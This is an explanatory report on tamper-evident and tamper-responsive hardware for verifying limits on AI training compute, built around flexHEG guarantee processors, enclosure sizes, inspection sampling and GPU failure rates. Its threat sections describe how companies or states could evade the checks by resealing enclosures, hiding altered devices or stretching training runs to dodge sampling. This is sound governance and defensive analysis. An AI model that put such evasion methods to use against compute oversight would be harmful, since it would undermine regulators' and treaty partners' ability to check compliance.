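# Building tamper protection and monitoring into AI hardware: the trade-offs with cooling, cost, speed and manufacture

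## What tamper protection and monitoring add to an AI server

Proposals for tamper protection and monitoring would build security equipment into the computers that train and run large AI models. Monitoring parts would record or check what the chips compute. A physical barrier would keep the owner from interfering with those parts, or at least make interference evident. With both, a company could prove to a regulator, or one state to another, without handing over its code or data, that it had kept to an agreed limit.

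The proposals start from hardware because large models need so much of it. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 accelerators (chips built for AI computation, together with their attached memory). Petrie and Aarne (2025) add in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that the supply chain is highly concentrated, with NVIDIA designing most of the accelerators now in use and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufacturing them, although Google, AMD, Amazon, Intel and Huawei have competing designs.

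### The parts of an AI rack

Much of the newest AI hardware comes as complete racks, which are cabinets about 2.2 metres tall. The example here is the GB200 NVL72, whose mechanical design NVIDIA published in 2024. Later racks have most of the same layout.

The die is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. The rack's accelerators are Blackwell GPUs (graphics processing units), each with two dies that have 208 billion transistors between them. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the dies in the same package and hold the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Data traffic is heaviest between the dies and the HBM and falls with distance from the dies. In NVIDIA's older H100, according to Petrie and Aarne, about 3 terabytes a second pass between die and HBM, 900 gigabytes a second go to neighbouring GPUs, and 128 gigabytes a second go towards the wider network.

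One circuit board carries two GPUs and a Grace CPU, a general-purpose processor that sends them work. Two boards fit in a compute tray, a flat metal drawer about 4.4 centimetres high, and eighteen trays hold 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in total. Buyers vary this layout, and an enclosure shaped for the standard board might not fit their versions. Meta's, for example, pairs each Grace CPU with one GPU instead of two, according to slides from the chip industry conference Hot Chips (2025).

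Nine switch trays sit between the compute trays, with ten compute trays on one side and eight on the other in the layout shown at Hot Chips (2025). The switch trays are part of NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. More than 5,000 copper cables at the back of the rack let any GPU exchange 1.8 terabytes a second with the others. NVIDIA says this is 36 times the speed of 400-gigabit Ethernet. The speed matters because developers often split one model across many GPUs. In one common method, every GPU has to send its results to every other GPU at each layer, and a late message leaves the other GPUs idle.

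Data leaves the rack through network interface controllers, or NICs. Each GB200 board has two for the back-end network, which joins racks into a cluster. A separate front-end network connects the rack to storage and the internet. The operator supervises the machines over a third, slower network. This network connects to the baseboard management controller, a small computer that monitors the physical state of the tray, including its power use. In the NVL72, this controller sits on a plug-in module, so technicians can replace it without replacing the board.

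Liquid carries away most of the heat. It flows through cold plates, which are metal blocks pressed against the chips, and returns through vertical pipes called manifolds to a unit that cools it and pumps it round again. Supermicro's *SuperCluster GB200 NVL72* describes such a loop. The loop has to handle about 120 kilowatts per rack. A copper bar at the back of the rack delivers up to 1,400 amperes. Pushing all the trays onto their connectors takes so much force that NVIDIA added over 45 kilograms of steel to the frame.

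Two generations have followed. The GB300 NVL72 kept the mixture of liquid and air, and in Lenovo's version liquid cools 85% of the rack. The current product is the Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA lists as in full production. It brought in $20 billion in its first quarter of sales, as Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reported. By the start of December 2026 NVIDIA was shipping more than 1,000 of these racks a month, or some 72,000 GPUs, according to 박 (2026), in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*. The number of chips per rack has stayed the same while nearly everything else has grown, as figures from NVIDIA show:

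| | GB200 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 72 Blackwell | 72 Rubin |
| CPUs | 36 Grace | 36 Vera |
| Transistors per GPU | 208 billion | 336 billion |
| NVLink speed per GPU | 1.8 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s |
| CPU-to-GPU link | 0.9 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
| Confidential computing on the CPU | No | Yes |

### The guarantee processor and the secure enclosure

A guarantee processor is a small, auditable processor that monitors how an accelerator is used and checks that use against agreed rules. It could read the accelerator's memory, count its operations, inspect its network traffic or measure its power draw. Petrie and Aarne prefer a dedicated part to the accelerator's own circuits because a small, simple processor is easier for outsiders to audit, and its designers can publish the whole design without revealing the accelerator maker's trade secrets. It could go in several places, from the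 accelerator die to the NIC. If all data entering or leaving the accelerator must pass through it, it is an interlock and can block data as well as inspect it.

Petrie and Aarne work through one possible rule, a cap on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Each guarantee processor counts the operations on its own accelerator. When that accelerator sends a result to another, the guarantee processor attaches a log with a separate entry for every accelerator that contributed. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and passes it back. If the log held only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. Separate entries ensure that A's 2,000 operations are counted only once, giving the correct total of 3,000. When training ends, the guarantee processor signs a certificate that the total is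 under the cap. An inspector can check the signature without learning anything else about the model.

The certificate is only as trustworthy as the physical protection behind it. An owner with the right tools could feed the guarantee processor false readings, reset its counter, or extract its secret signing key and forge certificates. The processor therefore needs a secure enclosure, which is a physical barrier around a chip, server tray, rack or room that reveals, hinders or reacts to tampering.

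Those three verbs correspond to three standard terms. A tamper-evident barrier leaves a sign of interference that an inspector can find later, like the button on a jam-jar lid that pops up when the jar is opened. A tamper-resistant barrier makes interference difficult, slow or expensive, as a good bicycle lock does. A tamper-responsive barrier detects interference as it happens and reacts. Some cash-transport boxes, for example, spray ink over the banknotes when a robber forces the lid. One enclosure can combine all three.

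Tamper evidence for AI hardware could be fairly simple, using seals and round-the-clock cameras like those nuclear inspectors use. Most data centres already have the cameras. An enclosure that responds to tampering is harder to build. One approach is to run a fine conducting track through the walls and continuously measure its capacitance or resistance, on battery power if the mains supply fails. If a drill cuts the track, the reading changes and the circuit erases the keys. A stricter design also destroys the accelerator, for instance by discharging capacitors into it at a voltage the chip cannot survive.

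An intermediate design derives the device's key from electrical properties of the wall, which differ slightly from one unit to the next. Engineers call such a feature a physically unclonable function. Breaking the wall destroys the key, and this requires no battery. Petrie and Aarne caution that a fast attack could succeed, because deriving the key might take seconds, whereas active sensors respond in closer to milliseconds.

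How much of this protection a server needs depends on its owner. A covert adversary will cheat only if the cheating is likely to stay hidden, so a seal that shows when it has been broken can deter them. An overt adversary is willing to break the rules openly, and will be deterred only if tampering would leave them without a working chip.

### Attestation and confidential computing

Data centres already use a related electronic measure called attestation, in which a device signs a statement about its identity and the software it is running. The chip computes a digital fingerprint of the software it loads and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer put in the chip. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the one they expect. Confidential computing uses attestation to let customers rent machines they do not control and run their software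 in a hardware-isolated, encrypted area that the operator cannot read. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, NVIDIA's early version covered only a single server, and NVIDIA did not claim that it could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. NVIDIA now advertises a version for Vera Rubin that covers the whole rack. The wider coverage helps, but it does not by itself stop someone who can open the machine and probe the chip. Attestation also does not prevent an owner from switching to software without checks, which only some form of control over the hardware would do.

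### From bank security modules to flexHEG

The nearest existing product is the hardware security module, a sealed computer that stores cryptographic keys and does calculations with them, so that the keys never have to leave it. It is usually a plug-in card or a separate box. Banks use them to check the PINs that customers type at cash machines. A US standard, FIPS 140, grades the modules on four levels, and most certified modules reach level 3. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices on sale at level 4, from IBM and the company Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, though researchers did extract a key from an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available today, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

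The requirements for a bank's module are also easier to meet. A typical one produces at most about 10,000 signatures a second, which is very little data compared with the terabytes that pass through an accelerator. Its designers never had to fit it around a chip with an accelerator's shape or heat output.

David Dalrymple, of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), developed the original concept of giving AI chips comparable protection, along with a processor to check their use. It is called flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (August 2024) sets two conditions. There must be no feasible way to bypass the check, even by highly sophisticated tampering, without leaving the chip permanently inoperable. And decision-makers must be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.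 The memo outlines four layers: a secure processor (later called the guarantee processor), the inputs it needs to judge compliance, tamper detection with a self-disabling mechanism, and a power source independent of the mains. One suggestion for the last layer is a circuit that uses electricity to keep a reactive material on the chip from igniting, so that cutting the power would set it off.

Later that month Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, presented flexHEG as an extended form of confidential computing. They were confident that some variant could work, but left open whether it could be secure enough without affecting the whole package's price and performance too much. A prototype using off-the-shelf parts was under way at a cost of under $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor, but they did not intend it to meet the full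 security requirements.

Three reports commissioned by ARIA followed in 2025. Petrie and Aarne wrote the technical report, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) covers uses between states. The overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), loosens the original concept. Dalrymple had imagined chips that would enforce rules entirely by themselves and report to no one, so that no authority would even need to know where they were. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues consider this infeasible, at least for early versions, because a chip cannot observe its user's intentions and nobody could plausibly justify complete trust in a mechanism before it has been widely used. Occasional physical inspections are therefore probably necessary. The 2025 definition also covers devices that only verify past use,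 without enforcing rules.

If inspectors visit and the device only has to prove what it has done, a tamper-evident enclosure with no battery or self-destruct mechanism may be enough.

### What the additions draw on

Petrie and Aarne list 25 design goals for flexHEG, nine of which concern the burden on AI developers. They also want early deployment. For the hardware, those nine goals and early deployment involve five resources.

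Tamper protection can make an AI server harder to cool. A protective wall between the chip and its cold plate slows heat removal, and a wall further out has to let the coolant through. The added parts cost money, and operators may also need to buy spare accelerators if technicians aren't allowed to open a sealed unit to replace a failed one. The parts also need power and space, which are scarce in the compute tray. The tray is so full that NVIDIA redesigned the management module to make it 10% smaller than the standard. If an interlock delays data between GPUs, it also reduces network speed. Manufacturing takes longer too, because changes to the accelerator itself take years to design and even a simple fitting slows the production line. NVIDIA has cut the assembly time for a compute tray from more than an hour and a half for Blackwell to about five minutes for Vera Rubin, so spending ten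 minutes attaching and testing seals would triple it.

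## Deciding what must be proved, and to whom

How much protecting a server affects its cooling, cost, space, speed and manufacturing time depends mostly on what its owner has to prove, and to whom. If a company must show an inspector every year that it trained no model above an agreed size, seals and a trustworthy record of use might be enough. Another rule could require the company's chips to block the training of such a model, even if the company's own government orders it to go ahead. That requires an enclosure that disables the chip before anyone can reach the part that does the blocking.

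### Past use and future use

Petrie and colleagues call the first kind of guarantee verification. The owner makes a claim about what the devices have done, and someone else checks it. The claim can be negative. To show that it trained no model above the cap, a company can account for every job it ran, show that none contributed to such a model, and show that the jobs and idle time add up to the full capacity of its data centres. Verification does not stop the company from breaking the rule later, but the next check should reveal it. Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence can therefore be enough, as long as nobody could tamper with many devices unnoticed.

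Enforcement means that the guarantee processor blocks the forbidden computation. An outside authority may impose the rule, or the owner may accept it voluntarily for a fixed period and give up the power to remove it. Petrie and colleagues call the voluntary arrangement a binding commitment. A third option is an operating licence, a signed permission that expires unless an authority renews it. Expiry matters because the owner controls which signals reach the chip and could block an order to stop. All these arrangements fail if the owner can break into the enclosure and keep using the chip, so the enclosure has to disable the accelerator before a break-in succeeds. A seal would show the break-in, but the owner could still train the forbidden model.

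*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between mechanisms that give outsiders visibility and mechanisms that enforce rules. Among the open problems it lists are cost, lead time and protection against physical tampering, possibly by states. Enforcement depends more on solving the tampering problem than visibility does.

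It also makes false alarms more expensive. Suppose the tamper sensors in a cluster of 10,000 devices misfire on one device in a thousand each year. If an alarm only leads to an inspection, the operator has ten extra inspections a year, but if it disables the chip, the operator loses ten working accelerators a year and whatever they were computing.

The owner has to trust the equipment too. In the talk *flexHEG*, Davidad (David Dalrymple) uses three standard terms from information security to set out what each side must be able to rely on. The owner needs confidentiality (nobody else can read the data) and integrity (nobody else can alter them), whatever updates the authority sends later. The authority needs control over availability, meaning which computations the hardware will run, whatever the owner tries. The owner also needs to know that the authority has no undisclosed way of switching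 the machines off. Dalrymple accepts that someone can always slice a chip open, but he wants a chip attacked this way to "fail bricked", with its data inaccessible.

A domestic regulator might accept a cloud provider's word for much of this. Rival states may have no such intermediary, so both would need to be able to audit the design, and neither could rely on keeping the enclosure's workings secret.

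Enforcement might look like the safer choice wherever the hardware allows it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives a reason for doubt. Under a verification agreement, a state that discovers cheating can drop the limits on its own chips at once. Under enforced rules, a state that has secretly learned to bypass the mechanism gets a longer lead, because its rival's chips still obey the rules. In the accompanying model, keeping to the agreement has a value of 1, and breaking it first pays off if

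W × (1 − c) × p > 1

where W is the value of winning an AI race, c is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe for both sides, and p is the chance that the first state to break the agreement goes on to win. If W is 1.5 and c is 10%, cheating pays only when p is above 74%. If W is 2, the threshold falls to 56%. Nobody can measure these quantities, and the model treats defeat by a rival as being as bad as catastrophe, so it can't settle the choice. It does show why the speed of detection matters: the sooner the other side finds out, the closer p stays to one half.

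### The four threat cases

Petrie and Aarne describe four situations in which someone might attack a flexHEG system, and each has a different adversary.

| Case | Adversary | Hidden or open | What the enclosure must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic oversight | AI company | Hidden | Show tampering |
| Treaty verification | State | Hidden | Show tampering |
| Treaty enforcement | State | Either | Disable the chip |
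| Protecting model weights | Outside attacker or rogue employee | Usually hidden | Erase data and keys |

In domestic oversight, a company that wants to tamper with its machines has physical access to them, but anyone it involves might report it. Petrie and Aarne therefore expect a small number of trusted employees to do the tampering, on few enough devices that the company could report them as lost. Their own example of this kind of deception is less reassuring, because dozens of Volkswagen employees were involved in the modifications that let its cars pass emissions tests.

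A state trying to cheat on treaty verification could assign hundreds of specialists to the effort. It might also have helped design or manufacture the tamper protection, and could have left a subtle weakness in it. Petrie and Aarne still class such a state as a covert adversary, because if it broke the treaty openly there would be nothing left to verify.

With treaty enforcement, the state may stop hiding. It could then assign thousands of experts to find a flaw and exploit it in one accelerator after another. The mechanism also becomes a target, because a rival that had planted a backdoor could shut chips down or introduce errors that look like ordinary faults. Petrie and Aarne compare the second possibility to Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges.

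In the fourth case, the owner becomes the defender. Compromising one device may be enough to steal a model's weights, and an inspector who finds the broken seal a month later can't get them back. So the enclosure has to erase the data and keys as soon as it detects tampering, although it doesn't have to destroy the chip. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that each accelerator should frequently send an "all OK" signal, so that the operator can investigate any that stop.

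In all four cases the enclosure deals with only part of the threat. Attackers can also exploit firmware flaws, find loopholes in the rules, secretly connect clusters that are supposed to be separate, or steal the keys that authorise devices. An owner who gets in through a firmware flaw leaves the seal intact. Commercial confidential computing cannot replace the enclosure, because it generally does not protect against sophisticated physical attacks (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

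### What deters a covert adversary

Someone who wants to stay hidden will weigh the risk of discovery. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes the condition for deterrence from the cryptography researchers Aumann and Lindell:

probability of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

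Suppose a company expects to gain $100 million from a forbidden training run. If inspectors would catch it 95% of the time, a penalty of just over $105 million is enough to deter it. At a 50% chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed $200 million, and at 10%, $1 billion. If the law caps the penalty at $50 million, even a perfect seal or inspection scheme will not deter this company. For a state, the penalty for being caught is mostly what other states do in response.

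Cankaya points out that a covert attacker loses after a single failure, whereas an openly hostile one can keep trying. This gives better odds than usual to the defender, who can combine imperfect checks until cheating is no longer worth the risk.

### How many devices to inspect

Suppose a site has 10,000 sealed accelerators, enough to fill about 139 NVL72 racks, and the owner has altered 1% of them, or 100 devices. An inspector picks devices at random and, we assume for now, always notices tampering. Each pick has a 99% chance of landing on an unaltered device, so the chance that 300 picks miss every altered one is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Inspecting 300 devices therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered device.

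If the seal is weaker and the inspector notices tampering only half the time, each inspection has a 0.5% chance of finding tampering, and about 600 inspections give the same 95% chance of detection. As a rule of thumb, the number needed is 3 divided by the product of the share of devices altered and the chance of noticing, as long as the inspectors see only a small part of the fleet. The table gives approximate numbers of inspections for 95% detection at the same site.

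| Devices altered, out of 10,000 | Inspector always notices | Notices half the time | Notices one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 60 | 300 |
| 100 | 300 | 600 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 2,600 | 5,200 | Out of reach |
| 1 | 9,500 | Out of reach | Out of reach |

"Out of reach" means that inspecting every device once would still give less than a 95% chance of detecting at least one altered device. With ten altered devices and a seal that reveals tampering one time in ten, the chance would be 65%.

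An agreement can thus make up for weaker seals with more inspections. In the example, a seal that is half as good requires 300 extra inspections but does not further reduce cooling, power or board space. This approach works best when a violation requires many altered devices. Petrie and Aarne report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 accelerators in 56 days. If an owner of 100,000 accelerators had to alter that many for a secret training run, about 150 inspections would probably expose the run with a good seal, or 300 with the weaker one. If the same owner needed to alter only one device to copy out a set of weights, inspectors would have to examine 95,000.

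An owner can make detection less likely by training more slowly. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) derives a sampling rate for a related check, in which chips save snapshots of a model's weights at random moments and a verifier examines the logs of a sample of chips. The chance that a sampled chip took part in the forbidden run is H/(aTC), where H is the total computation in the run, a is the computation one chip can do in a day, T is the length of the run in days and C is the number of chips the owner has. Doubling T halves this chance. Applied to seals, the formula means that an owner who spread the DeepSeek-sized run over 112 days would need only 1,024 altered chips, and the inspectors would need about twice as many visits.

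The timing of inspections also matters. If inspectors spread 300 visits evenly over a year, they will have made 46 by the end of a 56-day training run. With 1% of devices altered, their chance of having found one by then is only 37%. Because the broken seals remain, the chance rises to 95% by the end of the year. But the owner already has the model by then, so the prospect of late discovery deters only if the penalty would still harm the owner.

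Sampling can also be used to check devices at the factory. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests extensive tests on one in every 1,000 finished devices. If an attacker slipped 1,000 compromised units into production, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. Testing three in every 1,000 would raise that chance to 95%.

### Where more inspection doesn't help

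The calculation for the weaker seal assumes that inspectors miss tampering at random, but a capable owner will try to make them miss it every time. Cankaya notes that attackers can practise in secret on replicas and use only the methods that work reliably. If the owner has learned to open and restore a particular seal perfectly, inspectors will find nothing even if they check all 10,000 devices. Adding a different kind of check helps more than repeating the same one. Two independent checks that each detect tampering half the time will together detect it 75% of the time, which reduces the inspections needed from 600 to 400. Cankaya doubts that seals will give full assurance against a highly capable state in the near future, if ever, and so assumes cameras, guards and controlled entry to the building, plus random inspections.

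More inspections also produce more false alarms. If 1% of honest devices look suspicious because of wear or careless handling, 600 inspections will produce about six false alarms, compared with three real discoveries in the example above. The owner can then dismiss all nine as faults, which weakens Cankaya's point that a single failure is enough to catch a cheat. As a remedy, the working paper proposes that both sides agree beforehand on a series of increasingly thorough investigations that ends in a finding of either technical error or malice. Without such an agreement, a 95% chance of detection could mean a much smaller chance of any penalty.

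A random sample includes only the devices that inspectors can reach. An owner might report the 100 altered accelerators as lost, or move them to a military site that is closed to inspectors, and the sample would contain only unaltered machines. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) distinguishes completeness, which means accounting for every chip that could train a model, from correctness, which means checking that the known chips do what their owner declared. Seals help mainly with correctness. Completeness takes other work, such as searching for small training sites hidden behind the electricity meters of larger businesses. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios for the United States, finding at least one such site of a secret network with 95% probability would take about as many visits as the country's workplace safety agency already makes, roughly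 30,000 a year.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes operating licences as one way to deal with missing chips. If an authority can show that it has refused to renew the licences of the missing chips, other states can be more confident that nobody is using those chips. But this brings back an enforcement mechanism, which needs an enclosure that resists tampering even if no inspector ever sees it. Chips at closed sites need the same kind of enclosure, unless the agreement excludes those sites.

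Extra inspections do not deter an overt adversary, because the owner has already accepted the consequences of being caught.

### The model of nuclear inspection

Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim for tamper evidence, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relies on, rather than try to be absolutely tamper-proof. Ansari bases this on three levels of adversary. Companies avoiding fees or reporting duties would mostly attack firmware and software. Well-funded groups outside government could carry out selected physical attacks. States have laboratories that can modify individual chips, but Ansari thinks modifying thousands would be economically implausible even for a state. Protection should therefore make cheating more expensive than compliance for the first two levels, and leave detectable traces when a state attacks its own chips.

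Petrie and Aarne are less confident than Ansari that physical attacks can't scale. They think a state that found a weakness could systematically disable the protection on many accelerators. The two positions are easier to reconcile if we ask whether the state has to hide its tampering. A covert team must open each device, alter it and restore the seal well enough to pass an inspection. A state that has left the treaty doesn't need to restore the seal, and can improve its method as it goes. Ansari's argument is therefore strong for verification but weak for enforcement.

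Seals are also only one layer of nuclear inspection. The IAEA keeps accounts of declared material, visits sites, watches them remotely, takes environmental samples and uses satellite images. Petrie and Aarne say some Cold War seals can apparently be broken, but they think doing this to a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without detection would be hard. The IAEA works with the consent of member states and cannot switch off a reactor. If a state expels the inspectors, the other members have a warning and some time to respond.

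Whether that is enough for AI depends on how much a state could do with its unrestricted chips in the meantime. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concedes that verification alone would become unstable if breaking the rules for a matter of hours could bring a decisive advantage, but in April 2025 it did not consider this particularly plausible. As long as that judgment is right, tamper evidence with frequent inspection is the better starting point for a treaty, because it avoids the parts that are hardest to build.

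### The practical requirements

The remaining requirements concern the people who have to buy and run the machines. They make up twelve of Petrie and Aarne's 25 design goals:

- little additional cost, with 1–2% as their rough guess for typical cases
- little additional power consumption
- compatibility with both air and liquid cooling
- a fit with standard racks and connections
- little effect on the delay and capacity of the links between chips
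- few false positives, in tamper detection and in the checks on workloads
- little effect on hardware reliability, which means either allowing regular maintenance or tolerating some failed parts
- a simple way to demonstrate compliance
- little disruption to developing and debugging models
- readiness for large-scale deployment by 2027
- compatibility with different types of accelerator
- integration at short notice, in case states agree on a treaty without years of preparation

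Most of these are easier to handle in a design that only has to prove past use. False alarms destroy nothing, and technicians can open an enclosure for repairs if someone witnesses the work and reseals the enclosure. The guarantee processor can also often monitor a copy of the data, so it doesn't delay traffic between chips. The main exception is the effort of demonstrating compliance. Owners have to admit inspectors, explain missing devices and keep records for as long as the agreement lasts, whereas mature enforcement might eventually allow most chips to go uninspected.

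## Choosing how much hardware to seal together

A secure enclosure can surround anything from a single chip to a whole data centre. Petrie and colleagues describe a basic design in which each accelerator has its own enclosure and guarantee processor, and an alternative in which several accelerators share one enclosure and one processor. The table compares five sizes, using the GB200 NVL72 as the example.

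| Boundary | GPUs exposed by one breach | Design work | Surface to defend | Fast links that cross it | Access for repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip package | 1 | New design for each chip | Smallest | To other GPUs, the CPU and the network | Replace the package |
| Board | 2 | New design for each layout | Small | To other GPUs and the network | Replace the board |
| Tray | 4 | Fits a standard drawer | Moderate | To other GPUs and the network | Slide out the tray |
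| Rack | 72 | Fits a standard cabinet | Several square metres | To the network | Open the rack |
| Building | Thousands | Adds to existing locks and cameras | Every wall, door and member of staff | To the outside world | Work inside as usual |

### Design time, surface and cables

Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be quicker to design and deploy because they don't have to fit closely around a particular accelerator. A wall around the chip package has to match its shape, leave room for its connections and let its heat out. A board-sized enclosure needs a new version whenever the layout changes. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 Hardware Architecture* lists four main rack formats for the GB200 alone, with further customisation within each. Trays and racks vary less on the outside, and the NVL72 follows an open standard for their dimensions. An enclosure the size of a building can build on the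 security already there. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes adding tamper-evident cameras that outsiders can access and verifiable controls on who enters.

Smaller enclosures are harder to attack on a large scale. Tampering with the logic on a chip takes advanced equipment such as a focused ion beam, which can cut and rewire microscopic circuits. A rack has several square metres of wall, with openings for power, coolant and data, and one flaw could give access to all 72 GPUs. In the earlier example, the owner of 100,000 accelerators needs 2,048 of them for a secret training run. That takes 2,048 break-ins if each chip has its own enclosure, but only 29 if each rack does. Inspectors have to examine about as many enclosures either way (roughly 140 racks or 150 chips for a 95% chance of detection with good seals), but with rack enclosures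 the owner has only 29 to restore convincingly and can spend longer on each. Breaking into a rack of Rubin GPUs also gives a thief access to nearly 21 terabytes of memory, compared with up to 288 gigabytes for a single GPU.

The main technical advantage of a large enclosure is that less high-speed traffic crosses its wall. NVIDIA lists 22 terabytes a second between a Rubin GPU and its memory, but only about 0.26 over PCIe, the standard connection for network cards and similar devices. A chip-sized enclosure keeps only the memory traffic inside, and a board-sized one also keeps the CPU traffic inside. Four GPUs in a sealed tray still exchange up to 14.4 terabytes a second (3.6 each) with the rest of the rack, over cables that would need encryption or other protection. Sealing the whole rack leaves only the slower network cables exposed.

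Enclosures can also be nested. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting a larger enclosure around a chip-sized one to make it harder for attackers to get their tools into place. For hardware that has to be ready within a few years, though, the tray and the rack look like the most practical sizes smaller than a guarded building. The choice between them depends largely on repairs.

### How often the hardware fails

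Petrie and Aarne would prefer that nobody could reopen an enclosure once it was closed. With many accelerators inside, that works only if failures needing repair are extremely rare or the enclosure contains spares. The best-known failure record comes from Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model, published in 2024. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, according to Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). Lablup is a South Korean company that makes software for running GPU clusters. Measured in GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour), the average gap between interruptions was

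16,384 GPUs × 54 days × 24 hours ÷ 419 ≈ 50,000 GPU-hours

At this rate, a single GPU would run for nearly six years between interruptions, a sealed tray of four for 17 months, and a sealed rack of 72 for 29 days.

Newer hardware has not clearly improved on this. Lablup recorded 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 Blackwell GPUs in late 2025, or one per 39,000 GPU-hours. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a job on about 32,000 GPUs at Meta had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, which is one per 83,000 GPU-hours if each server has eight GPUs. At 100,000 GPUs, the paper puts the rate at one failure every 18 minutes, or one per 30,000 GPU-hours. The table repeats the calculation with each figure, and its last column assumes that 14% of interruptions need a physical repair.

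| Record | GPU-hours per interruption | One GPU | Four-GPU tray | 72-GPU rack | Repairs to a 72-GPU rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | 50,000 | 5.8 years | 17 months | 29 days | Every 7 months |
| Blackwell cluster, 504 GPUs | 39,000 | 4.5 years | 13 months | 23 days | Every 5 months |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | 83,000 | 9.5 years | 29 months | 48 days | Every 11 months |
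| Meta, about 100,000 GPUs | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 10 months | 17 days | Every 4 months |

These intervals are probably somewhat too short for a sealed unit, because the records include software bugs and faults in network equipment outside it.

### Which failures need a repair

Most interruptions don't require anyone to touch the hardware. Salpekar and colleagues attribute 78% of interruptions in the 32,000-GPU job to hardware, but a hardware fault often clears after a restart. Of the seven GPU error codes that Lablup lists from its cluster, three need only a software restart, three need a GPU reset, and one needs a server reboot. An operator can do all of this from outside a sealed enclosure if the enclosure is designed to let reset commands through.

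The share of failures that clear this easily varies widely. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites 19 large training jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures, and a study of 256 GPUs in which it could resolve 73%. The remaining failures include some that needed only a reset, so neither figure gives the share that needed repair. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) comes closer to measuring that share. In one large deployment, 89 of 99 recorded failures resolved automatically. Machines that answer users' requests show a similar pattern. Most of the failures in *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) left the GPUs usable, and the typical recovery took four minutes.

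Even a recoverable fault can take a long time to clear. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) describes a GPU error that put a server out of use for 23 hours while its remaining jobs finished and it rebooted.

Some GPUs wear out. Their memory has spare rows that take over from faulty ones, and NVIDIA's rules call for a new GPU once eight rows in one section have failed beyond correction. Other GPUs fail with less warning. One on Lablup's cluster replaced 254 faulty rows without reporting an error, then disappeared from the system, and technicians had to replace it.

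The 14% assumption comes from *DumpsterCluster* (2026), which covers a year of running 128 second-hand NVIDIA V100 GPUs, a model introduced in 2017. Eight of the 58 incidents (13.8%) required a new part: five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU. Hardware this old is a weak guide to Blackwell or Rubin. At Lablup's failure rate, the assumption means about three repairs a year for every 100 GPUs. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites higher hardware failure rates from IBM, of 2–5% a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. If those rates are per eight-GPU server, they amount to 3–7.5 failures a year per 100 GPUs, which is close to the estimate of three repairs. If they are per GPU, sealing a rack for years would be impractical.

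### Sealing spares inside the rack

An owner can seal spare GPUs inside the rack to avoid opening it when a GPU fails. Petrie and Aarne compare this to solid-state drives, which contain spare memory to replace regions that fail.

Suppose the owner wants 72 working GPUs for four years. This is roughly the hardware's useful life: Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that a GPU generation stays useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor's launch. At Lablup's rate, 72 GPUs would have about 64 interruptions in four years. If 14% of them each put one GPU permanently out of use, the owner would need nine replacements on average. But the number of failures varies between racks, so nine spares would be enough only 59% of the time. For a 95% chance of keeping 72 GPUs working for four years, the rack needs 14 spares.

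The table gives the number of spares needed for 95% confidence under other assumptions. The numbers apply if failures are independent and spares do not wear out while switched off.

| GPU-hours per interruption | 5% need replacement | 14% need replacement | 30% need replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83,000 | 4 | 8 | 14 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 12 | 22 |
| 39,000 | 6 | 14 | 27 |

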